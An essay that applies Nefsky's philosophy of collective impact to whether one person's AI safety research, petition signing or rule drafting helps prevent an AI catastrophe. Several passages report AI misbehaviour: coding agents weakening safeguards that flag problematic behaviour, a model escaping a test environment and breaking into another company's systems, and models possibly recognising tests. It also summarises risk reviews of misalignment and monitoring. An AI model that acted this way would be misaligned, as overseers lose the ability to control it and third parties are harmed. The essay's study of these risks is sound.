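# Helping to prevent AI catastrophe when success does not depend on you, and how this compares with contributing to the catastrophe

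## Why joining a safety effort can seem pointless

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence systems kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. Researchers, campaigners and officials are trying to prevent one. Many of them work in groups so large, or hold posts so easy to fill, that the result would probably be the same without any one of them. Moral philosophers discuss the same problem in voting, climate change and consumer boycotts. Julia Nefsky calls it the problem of collective impact in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). She says it arises whenever serious harm could be prevented or reduced if enough people made a certain choice, but one person's choice does not seem to make a difference.

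A researcher might have an offer from an alignment team, a group that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The team has eighty members and many other good applicants, so the researcher thinks that joining would not change what the team discovers.

Another person is wondering whether to sign a petition for an international AI regulator. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for one (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). If 400 signatures would not persuade a government to act, it is hard to believe that one more would.

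An official is helping to draft a rule that would require AI developers to report serious incidents. Ten colleagues share the work, and ministers and lawyers will rewrite their draft. If the official transfers, someone else will take over the official's clause and write much the same thing.

The signer's contribution seems too small to make a difference, while the researcher and the official seem easy to replace. Either reason can make a person doubt that joining has a point. Any of the three could be mistaken about this, as a new team member sometimes has an idea that nobody else would have had. The puzzle concerns people who have considered that possibility and still reasonably expect the same result whether or not they join.

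### The no-difference argument

Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. The outcome will be the same whether or not I act.
2. An act that does not change the outcome does nothing towards it.
3. If an act does nothing towards an outcome, the outcome gives me no reason to do it.
4. So the outcome gives me no reason to act.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. The researcher may still want the salary, and the signer may enjoy the company of other signers, but the conclusion takes away the reason they joined. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, a short account of her research, Nefsky adds that if the argument is sound, people in this position lack even a weak moral reason to take part, let alone a duty. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this, because the badness of human extinction gives no reason to do something that does nothing at all towards preventing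 it.

The argument survives the usual retort, "What if everyone thought like that?" If everyone did, there would be no team, no petition and no rule. But the argument's first step is a claim about one person, given what the others are in fact doing, and if the others began to leave, it would stop being true of those who remained. Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher who wrote an early essay on the subject in 1975, also found the retort weak. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, his main complaint is that it is unclear how to describe the act that everyone is supposed to be doing. Everyone telling lies, for example, is different from everyone telling lies to prevent a murder.

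### The same argument as an excuse

The same four steps can be applied to contributing to the danger. An employee of an AI developer can replace "join the safety effort" with "refrain from adding to the danger" and use the steps to argue that there is no reason to stop. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 essay, starts with a case of this kind, in which a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it otherwise.

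People in AI have said much the same. In June 2025 Elon Musk explained his decision to stop holding back on AI and humanoid robots by saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". The remark appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that campaigns against building superintelligence. The page also sketches an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone, believes their own work barely changes the odds, and enjoys the money and respect. The page, which is openly hostile to the AI companies, says such reasoning explains only part of what happens there.

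A former insider's account gives some support to this picture. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a public statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A month later, in the open letter *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as they could.

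The no-difference argument is easy to confuse with another defence. According to Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), many safety researchers at AI companies feel that if they and their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Whether or not they are right, these researchers are claiming that things would go worse without them. An employee who uses the no-difference argument claims only that the danger will be just as great either way.

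Most people find the argument that their contribution makes no difference much less appealing as an excuse for contributing to harm than as a reason not to help. Yet the same argument leads to the same problem in both cases. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo observes of harmful cases that if everyone acts on the reasons they have, everyone will presumably do the harmful thing, and the bad outcome will follow.

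### Ten thousand pints of water

Philosophers usually test the argument on an imaginary case, where the facts are not in dispute. The standard case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which adapts it from Glover. In the version that Nefsky uses, ten thousand men lie in a desert in painful thirst. Ten thousand other people near the desert each have a pint of water. They cannot go in, but they can pour their pints into a cart, and a driver will take the water to the men and share it equally among them.

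If everyone pours in their pint, each man drinks a pint and the suffering ends. But each pint is shared among ten thousand men, so one person's contribution gives each man only one ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little for him to feel any difference. Each of the ten thousand people can therefore think that the men will suffer just as much without their pint, and take it home. If they all do this, the cart brings the men no water.

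Parfit thought it obvious that each of them ought to pour, but it is harder to say why. He stipulated that the water would relieve thirst and have no effect on health, because pain relief is the kind of benefit that most plausibly has to be noticeable to count. Then, with a thousand men and a thousand pints, he showed that requiring the relief to be noticeable has an absurd result. Suppose a hundred people have already poured, so that each man will get a tenth of a pint. One more pint makes no noticeable change. If a change that nobody can notice does not change how bad the pain is, the men's thirst is still at least as bad as it was before. The same holds for each of the remaining pints. So once all thousand have been poured, each man has drunk a full pint, and his thirst is still at least as bad as when he had drunk a tenth of one.

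Either pain can become slightly less bad without anyone noticing, or "at least as bad as" does not carry over from step to step. Parfit rejected the idea that a benefit must be noticeable. On his view, each pint does a very small amount of good to a very large number of men, so the first step of the no-difference argument would be false in this case. Nefsky is not persuaded that every case like this can be resolved by finding a difference that each contribution makes, and much of her work starts from the possibility that some cannot.

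Parfit also offered an answer that he hoped would work whether or not any single pint benefits anyone: the people who pour together benefit the men greatly, and each ought to pour as a member of that group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what makes a person a member of the group. Someone whose pint changes nothing can reply that the others are the group that relieves the thirst. The fact that people make a difference together therefore does not yet explain why any one of them should add a pint.

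### Making a difference, being part of the cause, and helping

The second step of the argument is that an act which changes nothing does nothing. This leaves out a distinction that an election can illustrate. Suppose Alvarez beats Brandt for mayor by 60,000 votes to 40,000.

An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. No single vote made a difference here, because Alvarez would still have won by 59,999 to 40,000 with one vote fewer.

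An act is part of the cause of an outcome if it helped bring the outcome about, even if it wasn't needed. Each of the 60,000 votes for Alvarez was part of the cause of her victory, while the 40,000 votes for Brandt were not. If the votes for Alvarez didn't count as causes because no single one was needed, then none of the votes would have caused her victory, which would be strange.

Nefsky uses "helping" to mean being a part of the cause that is not superfluous. An act is superfluous when it can do nothing useful towards the outcome. A vote could be part of the cause and still not help if, in a variant of the election story, corrupt officials have resolved to forge however many ballots Alvarez needs and nothing can stop them. She gets her 60,000 genuine votes, and they forge none. Those votes still elected her, but she was going to win however few people turned out, so none of her voters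 did anything useful towards her victory.

In the honest election, by contrast, a person voting at noon added to a total that might have turned out too low. Nefsky holds that this vote could help, even though it did not decide the result. Any act that makes a difference also helps, as she uses the word. People dispute whether an act that makes no difference can help, and the answer depends on the exact test for whether an act is superfluous.

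Nefsky argues that ordinary voters already think this way. Writing before the 2016 American presidential election, she supposed that Hillary Clinton would face Donald Trump. She suggested that many people would vote for Clinton because they thought their ballot would help put her in the White House, not because they thought it might decide the result. If pressed, such a voter would probably fall back on civic duty or showing support. Nefsky presents this as a conjecture about what voters think, and even if she is right, the voters may be confused. But it does suggest that the second step is less obviously true than it looks.

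### Where people resist the argument

There are two main replies. One is to deny the first step. On this view, every act has at least some chance of being pivotal, meaning that without it the total would fall just short of what the outcome requires, and a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can be reason enough to act. The other reply, Nefsky's, is to deny the second step without disputing the first, because an act can help to bring about an outcome without being pivotal. She does not see the two replies as rivals and thinks both may be needed to understand real cases.

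Some philosophers instead appeal to fairness, to what an act expresses, or to the value of taking part in something good. Nefsky accepts that such reasons exist but doubts that they are enough on their own. Telling someone to do their part by pouring their pint of water into the cart makes sense only if pouring it in is useful. If the point is to show solidarity, they could hold up a supportive banner and keep the water.

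Serious researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent for something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Both figures appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which says company leaders' estimates are too low. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. These are personal guesses about somewhat different events, all from people who take the danger seriously. Bengio writes that he long thought of it as remote. The no-difference argument does not depend on which estimate is right, though. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 may each expect their own work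 to leave it unchanged.

Does someone who expects the result to be the same without them still have good reason to join an effort to prevent an AI catastrophe? If so, does an act's potential to help prevent a catastrophe count in its favour just as the potential to help cause one counts against the work of the employee who adds to the danger?

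## The test for whether a contribution helps

Nefsky's reply to the no-difference argument needs a way to distinguish an act that can help bring about an outcome from one that is merely among its causes. She proposed a test in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). Suppose that a person's act of some type, X-ing, could be part of what causes an outcome, Y. Then the act is not superfluous, and could help, if and only if, at the time of acting, Y might fail "to come about due, at least in part, to a lack of X-ing".

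In the desert case, X-ing is pouring water into the cart and Y is the relief of the men's thirst. When someone is about to add a pint, the men could still go thirsty partly because too little water was poured in. The pint can therefore help, even if none of the men would notice its absence.

Nefsky finds three conditions in this one sentence, and Fanciullo lists them:

1. Y could happen.
2. Y could fail to happen.
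3. Y could fail to happen at least partly because there were too few acts of X-ing.

Some conditions on the list overlap. If an outcome could fail for lack of X-ing, it follows that the outcome could fail. And as Gunnemyr (2021) points out in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, the supposition at the start already implies that Y is possible, because an act cannot be part of the cause of something that never happens. Checking the conditions one at a time is still useful, since an act can be superfluous in different ways.

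### The parking meter and the sinking ship

Nefsky's own example of a superfluous act is a driver at a parking meter. The meter has enough money on it to last until six, when parking becomes free. The driver knows this but puts in more coins anyway. Later the police come past, see a time after six on the meter and write no ticket. The extra coins are part of the reason there is no ticket, because they are part of the reason the meter shows that time, but they were no use to the driver. As Fanciullo explains, a ticket was still possible, since the car might have been over the line or too far from the kerb, but a ticket for lack of money in the meter was not. The case meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

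Suppose passengers on a leaking ship are bailing out water with buckets. The ship has pumps that cannot break down and will start just before it is too late, but the passengers bail so fast that the pumps never need to run. Their bailing keeps the ship afloat, and each bucketful is part of the cause. But this case already fails the second condition, because the ship was never going to sink. If the ship had no pumps and a hole too big for any amount of bailing, the case would fail the first condition, because staying afloat would be impossible.

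Cases where somebody else would replace you differ from the case of the pumps, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) discusses acts that make no difference because somebody else would otherwise do much the same thing. Glover's weapons scientist is an example. The research might have large effects, but if somebody else is certain to do it should the scientist refuse, taking the job does not even make the research more likely.

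The researcher with an offer from the alignment team is in a similar position, because another applicant would fill the post. However, the pumps ensure that the ship will stay afloat, while the other applicant ensures only that the team will have eighty-one members, which may be too few to prevent a catastrophe. Nefsky's condition concerns whether too little safety research is done in total, no matter who does it, so being easy to replace does not by itself make the researcher's work superfluous.

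### Open and closed cases

In her later work, Nefsky calls a case open when the outcome is not yet settled and depends on what people do from now on, and closed when the outcome is already settled. The desert case is open, but it would be closed if a machine were certain to fill the cart whatever anyone poured.

Part of an outcome can be settled while the rest is still open. Nefsky notes that climate change will do serious harm whatever anyone does, but that how bad it gets depends heavily on future emissions. She contrasts this with an imaginary world past a tipping point, where the worst will happen even if emissions fall. Cutting emissions could help in the actual world but not in the imaginary one. Similarly, AI has already done some harm, which safety work can't undo, but whether it will cause a catastrophe is a separate question.

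Even in an open case, passing the test means only that an act *could* help. It does help only if Y comes about and the act is part of the cause. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) show that an act's chance of helping can be far greater than its chance of making a difference. They imagine an American general election in which the better candidate has about a 50 percent chance of winning. One vote might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. But the candidate could still lose for lack of votes, so on Nefsky's account every vote for that candidate will have helped if the candidate wins. The same vote therefore has about a 50 percent chance of helping. Nye and colleagues think the smaller number should guide the voter, so they dispute the strength of the reason rather than the arithmetic.

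### Applying the test to AI catastrophe

Let Y be the outcome that no AI catastrophe happens before the end of 2040. The exact year is arbitrary, but Y needs an end date because otherwise a catastrophe might always happen later, and nobody could ever say that Y had come about.

The first candidate for X is safety research, which could be part of what secures Y. For example, researchers might find a way to tell when an AI system is hiding its aims. A developer might use the method on a new system, discover that the system would try to escape human control, and decide not to release it. If that system would have been powerful enough to succeed, the research would be part of the reason there was no catastrophe.

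A catastrophe could happen partly for lack of such research. Suppose the method needs two more years of work, and the developer checks the system with existing tools, finds nothing wrong and releases it. Competition between companies and weak laws might also help explain the catastrophe. But Nefsky's condition includes the words "at least in part", so the lack of research does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

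Campaigning works indirectly, through other people's decisions. A legislature might require outside inspections of advanced AI systems, partly because thousands of people signed a petition for them, and an inspector might then stop a dangerous release. Or the bill might fail because legislators heard from hardly anyone except the companies, and a system that nobody inspected might go on to cause the catastrophe. If both outcomes are real possibilities, signing the petition can help.

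Campaigning can also fail the test while the danger remains. If governments have already created the regulator that a petition calls for, another signature does not help. A catastrophe might still happen, but not because the petition had too few signatures. Much the same is true of a researcher who checks a result that nine other teams have already confirmed.

### Is the outcome still open?

All of this assumes that a catastrophe is possible but not inevitable. The estimates from Legg, Amodei and, in 2026, Hubinger differ a lot, but none is 0 or 100 percent. These estimates show that the outcome is uncertain to the people who made them, but it could already be settled, just as a person can reasonably give heads a 50 percent chance after the coin has landed under a cup.

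Current AI systems and the protections around them provide more direct evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considered whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they have aims or habits their developers did not intend. It concluded that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected their behaviour in general and was still unknown to the company. But it thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

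METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed that part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and found its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

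METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examines the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic gave the reviewers much more private data for this review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

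A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models very low, though not entirely negligible. That report differed in scope from the 2026 documents, so comparing them does not show whether the risk has grown.

These documents assess one company's models over a few months and do not forecast 2040, but they are evidence against both kinds of certainty. If models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, more capable ones may not be safe. But neither METR review found that existing models had already made a catastrophe impossible to prevent. The documents also bear on the third condition, because several of the weaknesses they describe are gaps in safety research. For example, Anthropic cannot be sure how often its models recognise a test. If a dangerous model passed its tests because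 it recognised them, and then caused a catastrophe, the lack of research into better tests would be partly responsible.

### Two people who cannot help

Some people would reject all this evidence. Someone might be certain, for example, that by 2040 a system nobody can control will have killed everyone, whatever anyone does now. If this person is right, Y cannot happen, so no research or campaign can help to bring it about.

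Someone might be certain that AI systems will never be both powerful enough and hostile enough to cause a catastrophe, even if every safety team closes tomorrow. On that view, joining an alignment team doesn't help prevent a catastrophe, because none would happen anyway.

The test fails for these two only because they are certain. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 percent still thinks Y could happen, so the test can succeed, even if the reason turns out to be weak. The test can also succeed for someone who is certain of doom if it is applied to a different outcome. A person who is certain that a catastrophe will come by 2040 may think people could still delay it beyond 2030, and that research or campaigning might help.

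A person can also think that the outcome is wide open and still consider safety work superfluous. They might believe that everything depends on whether developers run out of chips and electricity before they can build a dangerous system. A catastrophe would then be possible, but a lack of safety research would not be part of the reason for it. This person sees safety researchers much as Nefsky sees the driver at the parking meter, who might get a ticket, but not because the meter has too few coins in it.

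### Reasons when nobody knows

Nobody knows whether any of these people is right. Philosophers deal with this kind of ignorance by distinguishing a person's objective reasons, which depend on the facts whether or not the person knows them, from subjective reasons, which depend on how things look to that person. Gunnemyr says that Nefsky's test identifies objective reasons, and gives the example of someone who has an objective reason to pour but doesn't know it, because they don't realise that the water in the cart will go to the thirsty men.

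If a catastrophe is already unavoidable, the signer has no objective reason of this kind to sign the petition. But as far as the signer can tell, signing could help, and Nefsky accepts that this is enough for a subjective reason.

But a subjective reason needs some evidence that the act could help. Ignorance alone should not be enough, because people could then acquire reasons by avoiding learning where a petition goes or who reads it. The risk estimates and METR's reviews are evidence that the outcome is open, but the signer would also have to look into whether this petition has any route to a government decision.

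The word "possible" also needs explaining. According to Gunnemyr, Nefsky means the possibilities that people should treat as live when they decide what to do. If the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen, every case is closed in one sense, including every election, but there can still be more than one possibility of the kind Nefsky means. She does not fully explain how to identify these possibilities.

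Nefsky rejects a very generous reading of the test, on which anything conceivable counts as possible. It is conceivable that everyone in a city will walk down the same quiet street at the same moment and that people will die in the crush, but she denies that this gives anyone a moral reason to avoid the street. She also says that a person who knows nobody else will pour water has no possibility of being part of a group that relieves the men's thirst. Knowing what other people will choose can therefore rule out the possibility of helping, just as a physical obstacle can.

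Pessimists about AI often predict that the companies will never slow down and that no government will ever make them. Such a prediction, even a fairly confident one, does not show that the other possibilities are no longer live. If the pessimists knew it was true, and if only a slowdown could prevent a catastrophe, then no contribution could help prevent one.

### What counts as the same kind of act

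The test depends on whether there might be too few acts of X-ing, so anyone who uses it has to decide which acts count as X-ing. Every act fits many descriptions, and the result of the test can change with the description. For example, someone who pours a pint of water into the cart is also pouring in some water, emptying a container and making a donation.

Suppose X is pouring in exactly one pint. Then a person who spills a mouthful on the way to the cart has not done X. If each amount counts as its own type of act, hardly anyone else will perform the same type as this person, and a lack of such acts could hardly explain why the men stay thirsty. Gunnemyr gives a similar case of an old steam car that runs on fossil fuel. Driving it contributes to climate change just as driving a petrol car does. But there are so few cars like it that driving fossil-fuelled steam cars, as a type of act, makes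 no difference to the climate. Under that description, the owner has no climate-related reason to leave the car at home, which is absurd.

If X is described too broadly, the test can count useless acts as helping. In another of Gunnemyr's cases, 9,999 people have pints of water and one person has a pint of sand. Sand poured into the cart will sink to the bottom and stay there. If X is "pouring one's pint into the cart", the men might go thirsty for lack of X-ing, so the person with the sand appears to have a reason to pour.

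Gunnemyr reports that Nefsky recommends using the more specific description for this kind of problem. That excludes the sand but gives the wrong answer about the steam car. Gunnemyr considers choosing whichever description picks out the acts that contribute, but that requires already knowing which acts contribute, which the test was supposed to help decide.

The difficulty also arises in cases less odd than the sand one. Nefsky imagines three walkers who meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine. A granola bar costs four dollars, and the machine gives no change. The walkers have a five-dollar bill, a ten-dollar bill and a quarter between them. The two bills together buy three bars, and Nefsky says that adding the quarter would be useless. But if X is "putting money in the machine", the hikers might well go hungry for lack of X-ing. Someone could narrow X to "putting in at least the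 price of a bar", but that would exclude some useful contributions. Nye and colleagues observe that if the third walker had a dollar instead, it would bring the total to sixteen dollars and buy a fourth bar. The value of a contribution depends on what the others have put in, which a description of the act alone leaves out.

### Why safety work is harder to describe

Safety work has no common measure, unlike water poured into a cart, where anyone can see how full the cart is and any pint can replace any other. One paper may do more than a hundred others, and a new law and a method of testing models cannot substitute for each other.

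If X is simply "safety work", it includes a panel discussion that nobody attends and a company web page that exists for publicity. A catastrophe could happen for lack of safety work, so even the panel seems to pass the test. A very narrow description creates a different problem. If an official is drafting a rule on incident reports and X is "writing this official's version of the clause on deadlines", only that official can do X. Asking whether a catastrophe might happen for lack of X-ing is then very close to asking whether the official might make a difference, but Nefsky's account was supposed to offer something to people who expect to make no difference.

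A defender can keep the broad description and let the strength of the reason vary. Nefsky allows that a good account might give people some reason to add a single molecule of water, provided that the reason to add a pint is much stronger. Similarly, signing a petition could help a little and a year of research could help much more. This is a sensible way to treat small contributions, but it requires comparing their sizes, which is much easier with water than with safety work.

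The answer is different for the sand, because Nefsky's test applies only to acts that could be part of the cause of Y, and sand at the bottom of a cart cannot relieve anyone's thirst. The same goes for the panel with no audience, if nothing else comes of it. Gunnemyr objects that Nefsky takes it for granted which acts could be part of the cause. One can trace a physical path from a pint of water to the men who drink it, but not from a safety inspection to a disaster that never happens. Gunnemyr points out that theories of causation based on physical connections have trouble with omissions. However, people can often follow the steps without a theory, as when an inspector finds a fault and the company holds back its system as a result.

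In practice, it is probably best to describe X as a job that many people share and that could plausibly affect the outcome, such as "finding ways to detect hidden aims in AI models" or "pressing legislators to require inspections". These descriptions are narrower than "safety work" and much wider than one person's tasks for the week. The researcher can then give a believable account of how a catastrophe might happen partly because too few people did that job. The official can do the same with "writing workable rules on incident reports". The people behind the unattended panel would struggle to give such an account unless they described their work as something grander.

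That last possibility is a weakness, because anyone who wants to feel useful can look for a flattering description. Nefsky does not claim to have removed every such difficulty. In 2023 she called it an open question what exactly makes a contribution useful, and said there could be other accounts along the same lines as her own. So a fault in the wording of the 2017 condition would not show that helping requires making a difference. Because of the weakness, though, the researcher, the signer and the official each have to say what their work is supposed to achieve, and by what steps, before they can tell whether it passes the test.

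## How contributions add up in research, advocacy and governance

A pint of water adds to what the thirsty men drink, but a quarter in Nefsky's vending machine buys nothing, because the two combine differently with what other people contribute. Contributions to research, campaigning and regulation also combine in different ways, which affects whether one more is superfluous.

### Four ways to combine contributions

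Economists study how contributions add up in their work on public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit a whole group, including members who did nothing to provide them. They traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules, in which the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution or as much as the largest. Economists also study cases where contributions achieve nothing until they reach a threshold.

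Suppose three neighbours contribute 2, 3 and 7 units of something. If each unit is a metre of shared road cleared of snow, their contributions add up to twelve metres, and anyone who clears one more makes it thirteen.

If the units are dollars towards a 13-dollar ladder, the neighbours have to reach a threshold. With 12 dollars they cannot buy the ladder. One more dollar from any of them would be enough, and any beyond that would be useless.

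When three neighbours throw ropes to a swimmer six metres from the bank, the outcome depends on the best effort, because a seven-metre throw reaches the swimmer even if the other two fall short. If each neighbour is building one stretch of a sea wall, the outcome depends on the weakest effort, because the sea will come in over a two-metre stretch however high the others are.

| How contributions combine | Result of 2, 3 and 7 | If the 2 becomes a 3 | If the 7 becomes an 8 |
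|---|---|---|---|
| The sum counts | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| A threshold of 13 applies | Not reached | Reached | Reached |
| The best effort decides | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The weakest effort decides | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Hirshleifer showed that people neglect a public good less when its level depends on the smallest contribution, and more when it depends on the largest, than when it depends on the total. The neighbour with the lowest stretch of wall cannot leave the job to anyone else, but a neighbour with a rope can hope that somebody with a stronger arm will throw first. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction. This is evidence about what people do, which may differ from what they have reason to do.

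Real cases often don't fit either of Hirshleifer's two rules exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the rules as extremes, with milder versions in between. In a milder version of the sea wall, the lowest stretch would matter most, but the height of the other stretches would still matter a little.

The neighbour who adds a metre to the seven-metre stretch does not help, in Nefsky's sense, because the extra height plays no part in keeping the sea out. A rope that falls short also plays no part in the rescue, but the person who threw it could have helped, because nobody knew beforehand which rope would reach.

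### Research: finding a technique and running the tests

Success in the search for a decisive safety technique depends mostly on the best single effort. If one team finds a reliable way to detect hidden aims in AI models, every other team can use it, and how far their own attempts had got hardly matters.

Suppose ten teams are looking for such a method, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding it in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. An eleventh team with the same odds would raise this to about 69 percent, so it has roughly a 3.5 percent chance of making a difference and about a 6 percent chance of being the first to succeed.

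If only the first discovery becomes part of the cause, the team's chance of helping is also 6 percent, which is less than twice its chance of making a difference. For the voter in the example from Nye, Youngman and Williams, the chance of helping was about 30 million times greater than the chance of making a difference. Nefsky's account therefore adds much less to the case for joining a race of this kind than to the case for voting. The losing teams may still help in other ways, for example by publishing their failed attempts so that the winner can avoid repeating them.

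The arithmetic also depends on the teams' chances being independent. If all ten try the same idea and will succeed or fail together, their combined chance is only 10 percent. An eleventh team with a separate idea would then add 9 percentage points, while one that copied the others would add nothing.

If an alignment team of eighty finds a method that works, the people who prepared the data and fixed the code also helped cause that success. A researcher who joins as the eighty-first member can help without having the winning idea.

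Contributions to testing come closer to simply adding up. Twenty testers who each try a model in fifty situations, without overlap, cover a thousand, and another tester covers fifty more. Monitoring a model already in use works in much the same way, because each additional hour covers behaviour that nobody would otherwise have looked at. People may find less in the later hours if they look in the most likely places first. But models can behave dangerously in so many situations that testers are unlikely to run out of new ones to try.

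### When duplicated work is useful

Whether repeating somebody else's work is superfluous depends on how likely the first person was to be wrong and whether the second would make the same mistake.

Suppose a safety test misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If a second team checks the model with an equally good test that fails independently of the first, both tests will miss the flaw only 4 percent of the time. The second check is a form of insurance, and most of the time it will only confirm what the first team found.

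If the second team runs the same test with the same blind spot, both will miss the flaw 20 percent of the time, and the second check adds nothing. Nine independent checks would all miss it about one time in two million, so there would be practically no need for a tenth. But if nine teams had used the same faulty method, someone who tried a different one could help a great deal.

The same distinction applies to people. Even if a team could easily fill a post, an applicant can provide insurance against the next applicant's mistakes, but only by bringing a different approach.

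### How much research AI now does

AI systems themselves now do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives detailed figures on how much agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, are speeding up the company's research. In October 2026, working without human help, its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

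Success also varied with the type of task. OpenAI estimated the success rate from August to mid-October at 79 percent for watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. All these figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could come from choosing more suitable tasks.

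The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. This figure measures how much the agents ran and is little evidence of how good their work was. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made a similar point about an earlier figure of 3.1 workdays, saying that the figure showed how much work OpenAI was handing over, not how many researchers agents could replace.

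Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

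### Does this make another human superfluous?

AI agents may make a person's contribution unnecessary for some tasks. Someone whose only plan is to watch training runs for faults, for example, is offering work that agents already do well and can do around the clock. OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep access to the agents for three months. This suggests many would rather lose some colleagues than lose the agents, although they did not say the remaining 60 percent were superfluous.

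AI agents would make human safety researchers unnecessary only if they did enough good safety research that a catastrophe could no longer happen for lack of it. None of these figures shows that. The same agents also speed up the development of more capable models, which gives safety researchers more work and possibly less time to do it. Whether a catastrophe happens seems about as uncertain as it would be without the agents.

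Human checks on the results are also particularly useful. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, two of the company's coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If agents do the research, run the tests and review the tests, one shared fault could get past all three stages. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes too, but theirs are likely to be different, so they could catch faults that the agents miss.

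It is less clear how long humans will keep an advantage in ideas. The people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra had come from humans. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge would last. Someone who could start work next month can reasonably expect to contribute something that agents cannot, but someone who first needs five years of training has much less reason to expect this.

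OpenAI itself has been putting more people onto safety. Its tally of contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. The company attributed this to new hires, to staff who moved across, and to the aftermath of an incident in July, when one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The tally is only a rough guide to effort, and a company can hire people it does not need. Still, an employer with some of the best research agents in the world did not act as though human safety researchers had become superfluous. (Whether a safety job at an AI company also adds to the danger is a separate matter.)

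### Petitions without a known threshold

Someone who signs a petition does not know whether a government will act once there are enough signatures, or whether each one slightly raises the chance that an official takes notice. Either way, the signatures can be useful only if somebody with power pays attention to them.

The largest recent example is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation behind it, announced more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October. By June 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. One more signature would have increased that total by less than 0.001%.

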